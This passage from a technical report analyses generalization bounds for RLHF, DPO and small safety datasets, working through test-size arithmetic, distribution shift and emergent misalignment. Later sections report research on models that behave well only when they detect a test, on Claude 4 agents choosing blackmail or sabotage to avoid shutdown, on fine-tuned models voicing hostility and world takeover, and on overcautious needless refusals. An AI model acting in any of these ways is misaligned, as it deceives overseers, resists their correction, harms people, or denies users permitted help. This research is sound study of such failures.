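The full-coverage theorem assumes that the average covariance over all prompts has no eigenvalue below some positive number s. With features of length at most 1, it guarantees this exact recovery with probability at least 1 − δ if

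n > (128/s²) · ( ln(1/δ) + d ln(432R/s²) )

The formula seems to grow only slightly faster than d, but s can't stay constant. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix add up to the total variance, which is at most 1 because no feature vector is longer than 1. With d eigenvalues, the smallest is at most 1/d. Substituting s = 1/d turns the main part of the requirement into

n > 128 d³ · ln(432Rd²)

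For d = 4,096 and R = 3, this is about 200 trillion prompts. Even with a single feature, the theorem requires about 1,300 prompts at 95% confidence.

The true requirement is probably much lower. V(θ) measures variation among all possible responses, so one prompt can cover many directions. In principle, a few prompts with thousands of different responses could make the matrix invertible. The theorem requires so many prompts because it guarantees that every eigenvalue stays well above zero throughout the ball. Tiny eigenvalues would allow exact recovery in theory but make training extremely slow.

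Li and colleagues consider full coverage unrealistic and use a weaker condition. The part of each new feature vector that lies outside the directions covered by the training prompts must shrink in length at least as fast as 1/n. Training then need not recover θ*, but the policy's reward minus the KL penalty still falls short of the best policy's by at most order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof uses algorithmic stability. All points where the gradient is zero give the training objective the same value. Replacing one prompt changes the gradient only slightly, so the policy's performance on any prompt can't change much.

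The rate contains no d, but its constant depends on the eigenvalues of V(θ). If the prompts cover k directions, the smallest positive eigenvalue is at most 1/k, and the main term grows at least as fast as √k. The published generalization bound is also vacuous at the dataset size considered here. With 1,000 prompts, R = 3 and 95% confidence, the bound is at least 20 even for k = 1, while the regularized reward can vary by at most 18.

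Two further theorems cover training that stops after T steps. The bound is of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2) for gradient ascent, which uses all the prompts at every step, and T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2) for stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt at a time. With 1,000 prompts, the two terms are equal after a million steps of gradient ascent or 10¹² steps of stochastic gradient ascent. The STAR-1 safety recipe takes about 40 steps. Unlike the convex stability theorem from the start of the report, these bounds improve with longer training, because the gradient gets closer to zero.

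In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the loss of reward fell in proportion to 1/√n and also decreased with more steps, as the theorems predict. A separate simulation confirmed that the covariance matrix becomes invertible more often as n or s grows. None of the simulations involved a language model, and the researchers warn that the linear reward may miss risks from more complex preferences.

### Bounds for DPO

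With single-token responses and fixed features, DPO is also a linear problem. Suppose the model answers "Yes" or "No" and training changes only the output layer. The margin is then

z = β (Δ₁ − Δ₂)·h(x)

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the weights for the preferred and rejected tokens, and h(x) is the final hidden state. The pretrained weights cancel completely, so distance from them is the natural quantity for a bound.

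Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, instead track how the margins change during training. Each training pair changes a new pair's margin in proportion to the dot product of their hidden states and to how much the two pairs' preferred and rejected tokens overlap, much like the tangent kernel of a very wide network. Im and Li assume K concepts, such as "risk-averse", each with one cluster of statements that fit it and another of statements that don't, with Q examples per cluster. At the stopping time they analyse, every training margin lies between 0.03 and ln 3 (about 1.1), so unlimited growth is not a problem. The final bound does not include the distance from the pretrained weights.

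In its simplified form, the bound on the true error is

2KQ² · exp(−Q^(1/4)/6)

With one concept and 1,000 examples, each cluster has Q = 500 examples and the formula gives an error bound of about 227,000, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 50% only when each cluster has about 6 billion examples. The theorem also requires d ≤ 5Q, so with d = 4,096 features it needs at least 820 examples per cluster, or 1,640 in total. The researchers also derive a tighter version.

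The theorem's qualitative prediction matched experiments better. When all the weights of a Llama-2 model were fine-tuned on 1 to 16 concepts from Anthropic's persona dataset, which has 1,000 statements per concept, margins on both training and test statements grew more slowly with more concepts. The published version, *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2025), focuses on this drawback of diversity.

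Im and Li's paper on noisy feedback analyses one pair of clusters on a sphere. If the clusters are concentrated and far enough apart, the true error is exponentially small in d after a limited amount of training, even when many labels are wrong. The theorem again uses fixed features and has no term for distance from the pretrained weights.

In the data they use to support their assumption, the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B had an average cosine of 0.956 with the mean of their cluster, which suggests tight clusters. The difficulty is that much of that similarity is common to both clusters. For statements about a "desire to remove safety precautions", the two cluster means were only 5.1 apart, an angle of roughly 2 degrees. For "willingness to make acausal trades", they were 18.3 apart, or about 8 degrees.

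The same figures give an estimate of the linear distance bound. To reach average margins of 1 on both clusters, the output layer must change enough to separate their means. With hidden states of length 140 and 1,000 examples, the main term is then at least 97 points for the better-separated behaviour and about 350 for the other. The bound depends on the hidden state's full length, though most of that length is irrelevant to the decision.

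The researchers fine-tuned all the weights on about 900 training statements per behaviour. Accuracy on the better-separated behaviour stayed high up to a larger share of wrong labels. An instruction-tuned model separated the clusters more widely than its base model and tolerated more wrong labels. These results support separation as a useful diagnostic, but with 100 test statements, the held-out bound for any one run has a margin of 12 percentage points.

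Both of Im and Li's papers count a pair as correct when its DPO margin is positive. A positive margin only means that training has made the preferred response more likely relative to the other. For example, if the rater prefers a refusal, and fine-tuning raises the refusal rate from 1% to 2%, the margin is positive but the model still answers 98% of the time. A bound on this error therefore does not bound how often the model behaves as the rater wanted.

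Other results instead bound how much reward the policy loses. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) gives the first such bound for a DPO policy, as a special case of a bound for labels flipped at a known rate. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) says that such guarantees commonly require reward margins to be bounded and Lipschitz. The logistic loss doesn't keep the margin bounded, so either the theorem has to assume a bound or the developer has to limit the weights.

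### When RLHF beats DPO

RLHF and DPO would reach the same policy with unlimited data and models able to represent any reward and any policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when these conditions fail. With unlimited data, the results depend on what each model can represent:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
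|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the best policy | equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Language model cannot | RLHF is at least as good | either can win |

With limited data, RLHF can outperform DPO even if the reward model can represent the true reward and the DPO model can represent the optimal policy. The reward model scores a finished response, while the DPO model has to choose the first token based on how good all its possible continuations are, which depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy, which can take more data to learn.

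The proof covers responses of two tokens, with fixed features and a reward that depends on only k of the d features of the first token. The squared error of the reward model is of order k ln(d)/n if the estimator can search for the best k features. The squared error of DPO is at least of order d/n. Neither rate contains the distance from the pretrained weights.

An earlier study that Shi and colleagues cite found that 4.2–7.5% of the features were enough for an effective reward model. With 4,096 features and equal constants, RLHF's error would then be 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than DPO's. But with 1,000 pairs both expressions exceed 1, and the lower bound for DPO holds only when the number of pairs n is at least of order d², which is about 17 million for d = 4,096.

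The experiments used datasets closer in size to the small ones this report covers. The researchers trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, either with DPO or as a reward model. With fewer pairs, the reward model learned the preferences better than the DPO model did, both for "better" and for "safer" responses. Training also changed the model's features, so the results support the explanation but don't test the theorem itself.

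### Wrong labels and raters who disagree

Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, are wrong. *ROPO* (2024) calculates the effect on DPO with unlimited data. If the true probability of preferring a response is p and a share η of labels is flipped at random, the model learns p + (1 − 2p)η. For p = 0.9 and η = 0.25, this is 0.7, so the model still ranks the two responses correctly, but the margin in log-odds shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85. With only 1,000 pairs, a large model can memorize the flipped labels, and the problem of growing margins returns.

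Label noise also makes a held-out test less precise. If 25% of the labels are flipped at random, a model with a true error of 5% disagrees with 27.5% of them. The developer can recover the true error by subtracting 25 points from the disagreement rate and dividing by 0.5, but the division doubles the margin for 500 test pairs from 5.5 to 11 points. This correction requires a known flip rate and label flips that are equally likely for every pair.

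Raters can disagree because their preferences differ, and correcting labels can't remove that disagreement. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The Bradley–Terry model represents this as a reward difference of about 0.4 in favour of short answers, just as it would if every user preferred short answers 60% of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that it isn't clear whether the resulting models satisfy users even on average. Shirali and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that even with full feedback from every type of user, no loss that trains the policy directly can both find the best policy with unlimited data and use samples efficiently.

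### Pairs that share a prompt

Bounds that treat every pair as an independent example overstate the size of many preference datasets. If a rater ranks five responses to one prompt, the ranking yields ten pairs. At that rate, 1,000 training pairs come from only 100 independent prompts, and 500 test pairs come from only 50. Counting test prompts instead of pairs raises the held-out margin from 5.5 to 17.3 points.

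In Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's theory, splitting rankings into pairs still gives a valid estimate of the reward, but n in the error bound is the number of prompts, not the number of pairs. The extra pairs can help by covering more directions. Using the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient than splitting it into pairs when there are many prompts.

### Responses from another model

Preference pairs often contain responses from the reference policy or from other models, so a reward model can rank those responses well and still misjudge the ones the trained model writes.

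If no response is more than C times as likely under the new policy π as under the reference policy π_ref, the reward model's average error on π's responses is at most C times its average error on π_ref's responses. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) restates a theorem by Song and colleagues that applies this idea to DPO. In that theorem, the loss of reward is of order C√ε, where ε is the error of DPO's implicit reward on the training distribution.

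The theorem requires the limit C to hold for every policy the model could represent, which is an extremely strict requirement for text. For example, if the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half, a policy that always writes that response makes it 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the best policy's responses. Its method trains several policies and combines them into a cautious estimate of how much better each response is than the average response in the data. The guarantee holds if this estimate never exceeds the true value for any prompt or response. A developer can't check that condition directly because the true rewards are unknown.

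## Small safety datasets: what a bound covers and what it leaves out

Safety datasets mostly pair harmful requests with refusals, but some also include helpful answers to harmless requests that look dangerous. A few hundred examples can change a model's behaviour substantially, so a guarantee that works for small n would be very useful. But developers want the model to refuse harmful requests unlike any in the dataset, and a generalization bound covers only new requests from the same distribution.

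### How few examples are enough

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three models with LoRA. Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores from an automated judge began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Results on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

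The safety examples also led to needless refusals. With 2,000 of them, the model responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that superficially resembled harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

Later work achieved large effects with even less data. The 1,000 examples in STAR-1 raised the share of safe responses from 35.8% to 90.3% in the smallest model Wang and colleagues tested, and from 68.4% to 96.1% in the largest. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training on ten examples came close to or surpassed the results of training on 1,000. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), a single example restored refusals in chat models that had lost them through harmful fine-tuning. Further examples added little safety and made the models noticeably less useful.

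Such small numbers of examples suggest that the models had learned to recognize harmful requests before safety training, so the examples only had to change how the models respond. A bound computed from so few training examples also guarantees very little. Even if a developer had fixed the model before seeing the examples and it made no mistakes on ten of them, the 95% upper bound on its true error would be 26%.

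Needless refusals remain the main side effect. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, built a set of 2,400 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless requests that look harmful. They compared it with larger sets by fine-tuning the same Llama 3.1 model on each. The table gives averages over six tests of harmful requests and five of harmless ones.

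| Training data | Examples | Unsafe responses | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Harmful requests only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless requests only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge (harmful only) | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak (both kinds) | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

Li and colleagues rank the datasets by a score that weights both kinds of mistake equally, and their own set comes first. A developer who cared mainly about unsafe responses would choose TRIDENT-Edge, which cut those by more than half again. The ranking was similar for Qwen3.5-9B.

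The form of the response also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each training response into a stock refusal and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Models trained only on the explanations refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe. Wang and colleagues instead added 915 harmless variants of their harmful requests. The models then answered 78.1% of borderline harmless requests, up from 68.9%, but the share of safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

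A developer needs at least two guarantees, one for harmful requests and one for harmless requests. A single error rate over both can be low even if the model often fails on the less common kind.

### What a perfect test score guarantees

Suppose a safety-trained model gives no unsafe responses to k independent held-out requests. If its true failure rate is ε, the probability of such a result is (1 − ε)ᵏ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the zero-failure bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

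true failure rate ≤ 1 − δ^(1/k) ≈ ln(1/δ)/k

Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3, the 95% limit is roughly 3/k. For 1,000 requests, it is 0.3%.

If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 test requests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. No 95% guarantee from a test of this size can be better, because the model can't make fewer mistakes. But a rate of 0.3% still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. A model with a lower failure rate can easily pass the test and still fail often enough that it could matter in a widely used product.

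| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 1,000 tests | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 5% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 100 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 10 |

Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a million would take about three million test requests without a failure. This is a limit of random testing that better mathematics can't remove. With fewer tests, a developer would need other evidence, such as an argument about how the model works.

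An average can also hide a complete failure on one kind of request. If questions about poisons make up 0.1% of requests, a random sample of 1,000 contains none of them 37% of the time, so a model that answered every such question dangerously could pass. Testing each category separately reduces this risk. With ten categories, 1,000 requests in each and no failures, a union bound simultaneously limits the failure rate in every category to 0.53% with 95% confidence. However, this takes 10,000 requests, and someone has to think of the categories.

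The guarantee also covers only the failures that the judge detects. If an automated judge misses one unsafe response in five at random, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.37%. If it consistently misses one kind of unsafe response, the test provides no limit for that kind.

### When use differs from testing

Let p(x) be the probability of request x in testing and q(x) its probability in use. The loss is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Then

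error in use = Σ q(x) · loss(x) = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · loss(x) ≤ max(q/p) · error in testing

The density-ratio bound assumes that a response to a given request counts as a failure in testing exactly when it would in use, and that every request that can occur in use can also occur in testing.

Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 0.3% of the test distribution and 30% of use, so it is 100 times as common in use. A model that fails on all such prompts and no others has an error of 0.3% in testing and 30% in use, which is the most the bound allows. The model has a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 test prompts without a failure.

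The looser guarantees that developers can compute from training data become vacuous much sooner. In the earlier case with 1,000 examples and 10% training error, the smallest LoRA-GT update had a limit of 24%. That limit passes 50% once the ratio exceeds about 2.1.

Nobody knows the ratio for every possible text. A developer can estimate it for broad categories, but this works only if the prompts within each category are distributed the same way in testing and in use. If a kind of prompt never occurs in testing, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no limit.

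A different calculation is more useful when only a small share of requests is unfamiliar. If a share s of requests comes from an unknown source and the rest follows the test distribution, the error in use is at most (1 − s) times the test error plus s. With a test error of at most 0.3% and 5% unfamiliar requests, the limit is 5.3%. The developer only needs to know how common the unfamiliar requests are.

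After training on STAR-1, the models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights gave only safe responses to the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a test of plainly harmful requests. The zero-failure bound limits the failure rate on requests of that kind to just under 1%. On 250 adversarially worded requests from WildJailbreak, the same models failed 6.4% to 7.2% of the time. These higher rates don't contradict the bound, because it applies only to requests like those in StrongREJECT.

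Small changes in the form of a request can matter too. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same requests written as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than those trained on instructions. A held-out test of only questions would not have shown this difference.

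### When failures are not random

The calculations so far assume that the remaining failures are random. The UK AI Security Institute points out in its alignment research agenda that this may not hold for very capable models. Learning theory typically guarantees good behaviour on all but a small share ε of cases, and assumes the exceptions are random draws from the data distribution. In the worst case, a sufficiently advanced model could control which cases it fails on.

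With ε = 0.3%, a model could fail on just three requests out of 1,000, but those could be the three where failure does the most damage. The expected harm could then be far greater than if the failures were random, even though the average error would be the same. The bound reflects this difference only if the loss measures the amount of harm. If harm can be arbitrarily large, that loss is unbounded and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies.

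The problem is harder if a model behaves well when it sees signs of a test and badly otherwise. Requests without those signs have zero probability in testing, so the density ratio is infinite. Adding more test requests of the same kind doesn't help, because the model passes all of them. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes deceptive alignment, in which a model complies selectively during training, as a worst-case failure outside the training distribution.

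UK AISI's agenda suggests some partial remedies. Continuing to train a model on data from its actual use would reduce distribution shift, though the guarantee would still be about averages. Another option is to combine many outputs so that no single response decides what happens. This limits the damage from any one failure but is practical only for tasks where outputs can be averaged.

### Training that generalizes too little

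*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety training at Anthropic failed to carry over from chat to agentic tool use. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models used ordinary chat. In tests where a model acted as an agent with tools such as email, it sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage to achieve its goal or avoid a shutdown. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

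They first generated scenarios similar in structure to the test and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant never took the unethical option. The rate of misaligned actions, averaged over three test scenarios, fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

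However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the warning sign without removing much of the underlying problem. A generalization bound for this dataset could likewise correctly guarantee good behaviour in new scenarios from the same generator while the model still misbehaved elsewhere.

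A very different dataset worked better. Its conversations show a user asking for advice about an ethical dilemma, so the assistant never has to act. Three million tokens of this data matched the best result from the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on an older version of the audit. That is about 1,000 conversations, if they were as long as the test-like transcripts. The result depended heavily on the quality of the responses. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate rose to 19%.

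No bound in this report would have predicted that advice would work better than examples of the correct action. The improvement occurred entirely outside the training distribution. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that explaining reasons teaches principles rather than isolated behaviours, but they say they don't fully understand why their methods work. They also warn that a 0% rate on their current tests doesn't guarantee safety in all situations.

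### Training that generalizes too much

Fine-tuning can also affect more of a model's behavior than the developer wants. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The resulting model sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements about harming people or taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

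The rate depends heavily on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting, but 6% on the 48 they had chosen in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

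Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared it with a version trained on secure code. This comparison separates the effect of the insecure code from the damage that any fine-tuning can do. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs.

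The misalignment also appeared late. Training took about 40 steps, as many as the STAR-1 recipe. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8, before any significant misalignment appeared. Stopping early avoided misalignment in five of the seven open-model runs that had shown it, while keeping at least 90% of task performance. "Avoided" here means that 720 sampled responses showed no statistically significant difference from the model trained on secure code, so a small increase in misalignment could have gone unnoticed.

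Other researchers doubt that the phenomenon is as robust as the first results suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it was sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate of misalignment can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same responses, and that researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects.

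These disputes concern how often the effect occurs and what causes it. Even one clear case shows that how a model behaves on new tasks like those in its training data is a separate question from how it behaves elsewhere. A bound for the model trained on insecure code would limit how often it deviates from the training examples on new programming tasks. The bound would not cover its answers to personal questions, and neither would a held-out set of programming tasks.

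### The broad solution can be the smaller update

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) connected this behaviour to the size of the update. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

Comparing this broad solution with a narrow one requires a model that gives bad medical advice but behaves normally otherwise. Mixing good advice from other fields into the training data didn't produce one. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the examples were bad. When only a twelfth were bad, the misalignment disappeared, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

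Penalizing the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs outside medicine worked. The model then gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

The researchers then compared the two solutions for a rank-32 LoRA, a rank-1 LoRA, and a single vector added to the model's activations. All three updates changed only one of the model's 48 layers.

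- **Size.** They rescaled each finished update to different norms and measured the training loss. The narrow update typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the broad update's.
- **Stability.** They mixed random noise into each update while keeping its norm constant. The narrow update's training loss rose faster in every setup.
- **Further training.** When they removed the KL penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model returned to the broad one.

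The broad model's lower loss is surprising, since the narrow model learned only the behavior shown in the training data. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggests that a narrow model has to recognize medical questions before giving bad advice, and that cross-entropy heavily penalizes the cases it misses. For example, a narrow model that gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 on 95% of questions but only 0.001 on the other 5% has an average loss of 0.45. A broad model that always gives it a probability of 0.7 has a lower loss, 0.36, even though its average probability is lower. The researchers had not tested this explanation, and a commenter objected that models should easily recognize a medical question.

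A linear model with two features shows why the broad solution can be smaller. Let the first feature be 3 on every request, and the second be 1 on medical requests and 0 on all others. Fine-tuning has to raise the score of medical requests by 1. The shortest change in the weights that does so is (0.3, 0.1), with length 0.32. It also raises the score of every other request by 0.9. The shortest change that leaves other requests alone is (0, 1), which is about three times as long.

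With 1,000 medical examples, the main term of the linear bound is 6.3 percentage points for the broad change and 20 points for the narrow one. Both bounds are valid for new medical requests. The broad change has the better guarantee because it uses a feature that all requests share, which is also why it affects every non-medical request.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning-rate schedule while training on risky financial advice. No schedule they tried gave meaningfully better behaviour on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. They cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who again found the general solution easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability.

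### What a preference for small updates implies

Distance limits and penalties favour small updates, and PAC-Bayes bounds are also tighter for models that tolerate noise. The broad solution in Turner and colleagues' experiments did better on both counts. Choosing the model with the tighter bound could therefore mean choosing the one that is misaligned on every topic.

The same preference could help when the training data show good behaviour. If the smallest update that fits 1,000 safety examples produces a general tendency to avoid harm, that tendency will carry over to kinds of harm that the dataset doesn't cover. This would fit the finding that training on ten examples can work almost as well as training on 1,000. But Turner and colleagues measured only updates trained on bad advice, and good behaviour may not have an equally compact representation.

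Even then, the smallest update might represent a cruder rule than the developer intended. Refusing everything that mentions weapons may take a smaller change than distinguishing a threat from a history question. The high refusal rates after training on harmful requests alone are consistent with this. If the dataset also includes harmless requests that look harmful, the crude rule no longer fits the data, much as adding non-medical requests would rule out the broad solution in the linear example.

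One fine-tuned model can also be closer to the original than another in weights but further from it in outputs. Turner and colleagues found that the broad solution had a smaller norm than the narrow one but about twice the KL divergence from the original model, on medical as well as general questions. A penalty on the weights would favour the broad solution, while a penalty on changes to outputs in other fields produced the narrow one. A developer who wants fine-tuning to affect only one task should therefore limit changes in the outputs on other tasks, which requires prompts from those tasks but no labels.

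Early stopping keeps the update small and reduces misalignment, which can be consistent with the preference for broad solutions because the two findings rest on different comparisons. Turner and colleagues compared separate solutions that had both learned the task, while Schreiber and Goldstein compared earlier and later points in the same training run. Stopping a run early can reduce a side effect even if the run would lead to a broad solution.

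### Part of a safety argument, or beside the point?

UK AISI's research agenda proposes building safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and identifying what each step still lacks. Experiments on current models may provide too little assurance about future ones, and a full formal proof of safety may not be achievable. The institute therefore favours mathematical guarantees that hold given enough resources, such as good human data and training time, combined with tests and evidence from inside the model.

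Its sketch for debate, a method that trains models to win arguments by being correct, requires the developer to show that the model learned to debate well, that debate rewards correct answers, that the model behaves similarly in deployment, and that being correct most of the time is good enough. A generalization bound could support the first claim by showing that the model's performance extends to new questions of the same kind. The claims about deployment and occasional errors need separate evidence.

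UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda for its Alignment Project, also gives the strongest reasons to doubt that this is enough. Infinitely many functions agree on the training data but differ on other inputs. Which one a model learns depends on its inductive biases, the preferences that come from its architecture, optimizer and training data. Because deployment always brings new kinds of input, these biases matter more than the training loss. *Learning Theory* adds that average-case arguments give little assurance if an attacker can steer the model into rare, unsafe states.

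On this view, a tighter bound for the training distribution doesn't matter until distribution shift has been addressed. The results with Claude support this view, because the dataset most similar to the test did not lead to the best behaviour elsewhere. For a 1,000-example safety dataset, a held-out test also usually gives a tighter guarantee, so a training-set bound adds little even where it applies.

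One open question in the agenda that bears on these gaps is whether a PAC-Bayes or compression bound could put an upper limit on the remaining probability that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards. Such a bound would need a distribution over attacks, and attackers can change their attacks in response to the model. Another is how quickly models forget safety constraints during further fine-tuning, and whether that rate can be bounded analytically.

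Distance from initialization may be more useful for bounding forgetting than for bounding the generalization gap. In the 12-layer example from the section on image classifiers, limiting how far the weights moved also limited the change in every score to 0.12. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most 0.24, because one can fall while the other rises. If the original model refuses a request by a margin of more than 0.24, the fine-tuned model must refuse it too. This holds for every input within the allowed range, whatever distribution it comes from and even if an attacker chose it.

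However, the example assumed layers with norms of 1 and no attention. In accurate language models, the product of layer norms is far too large for such a bound to be useful. A useful bound on forgetting would have to relate changes in a language model's weights to changes in its answers much more tightly.
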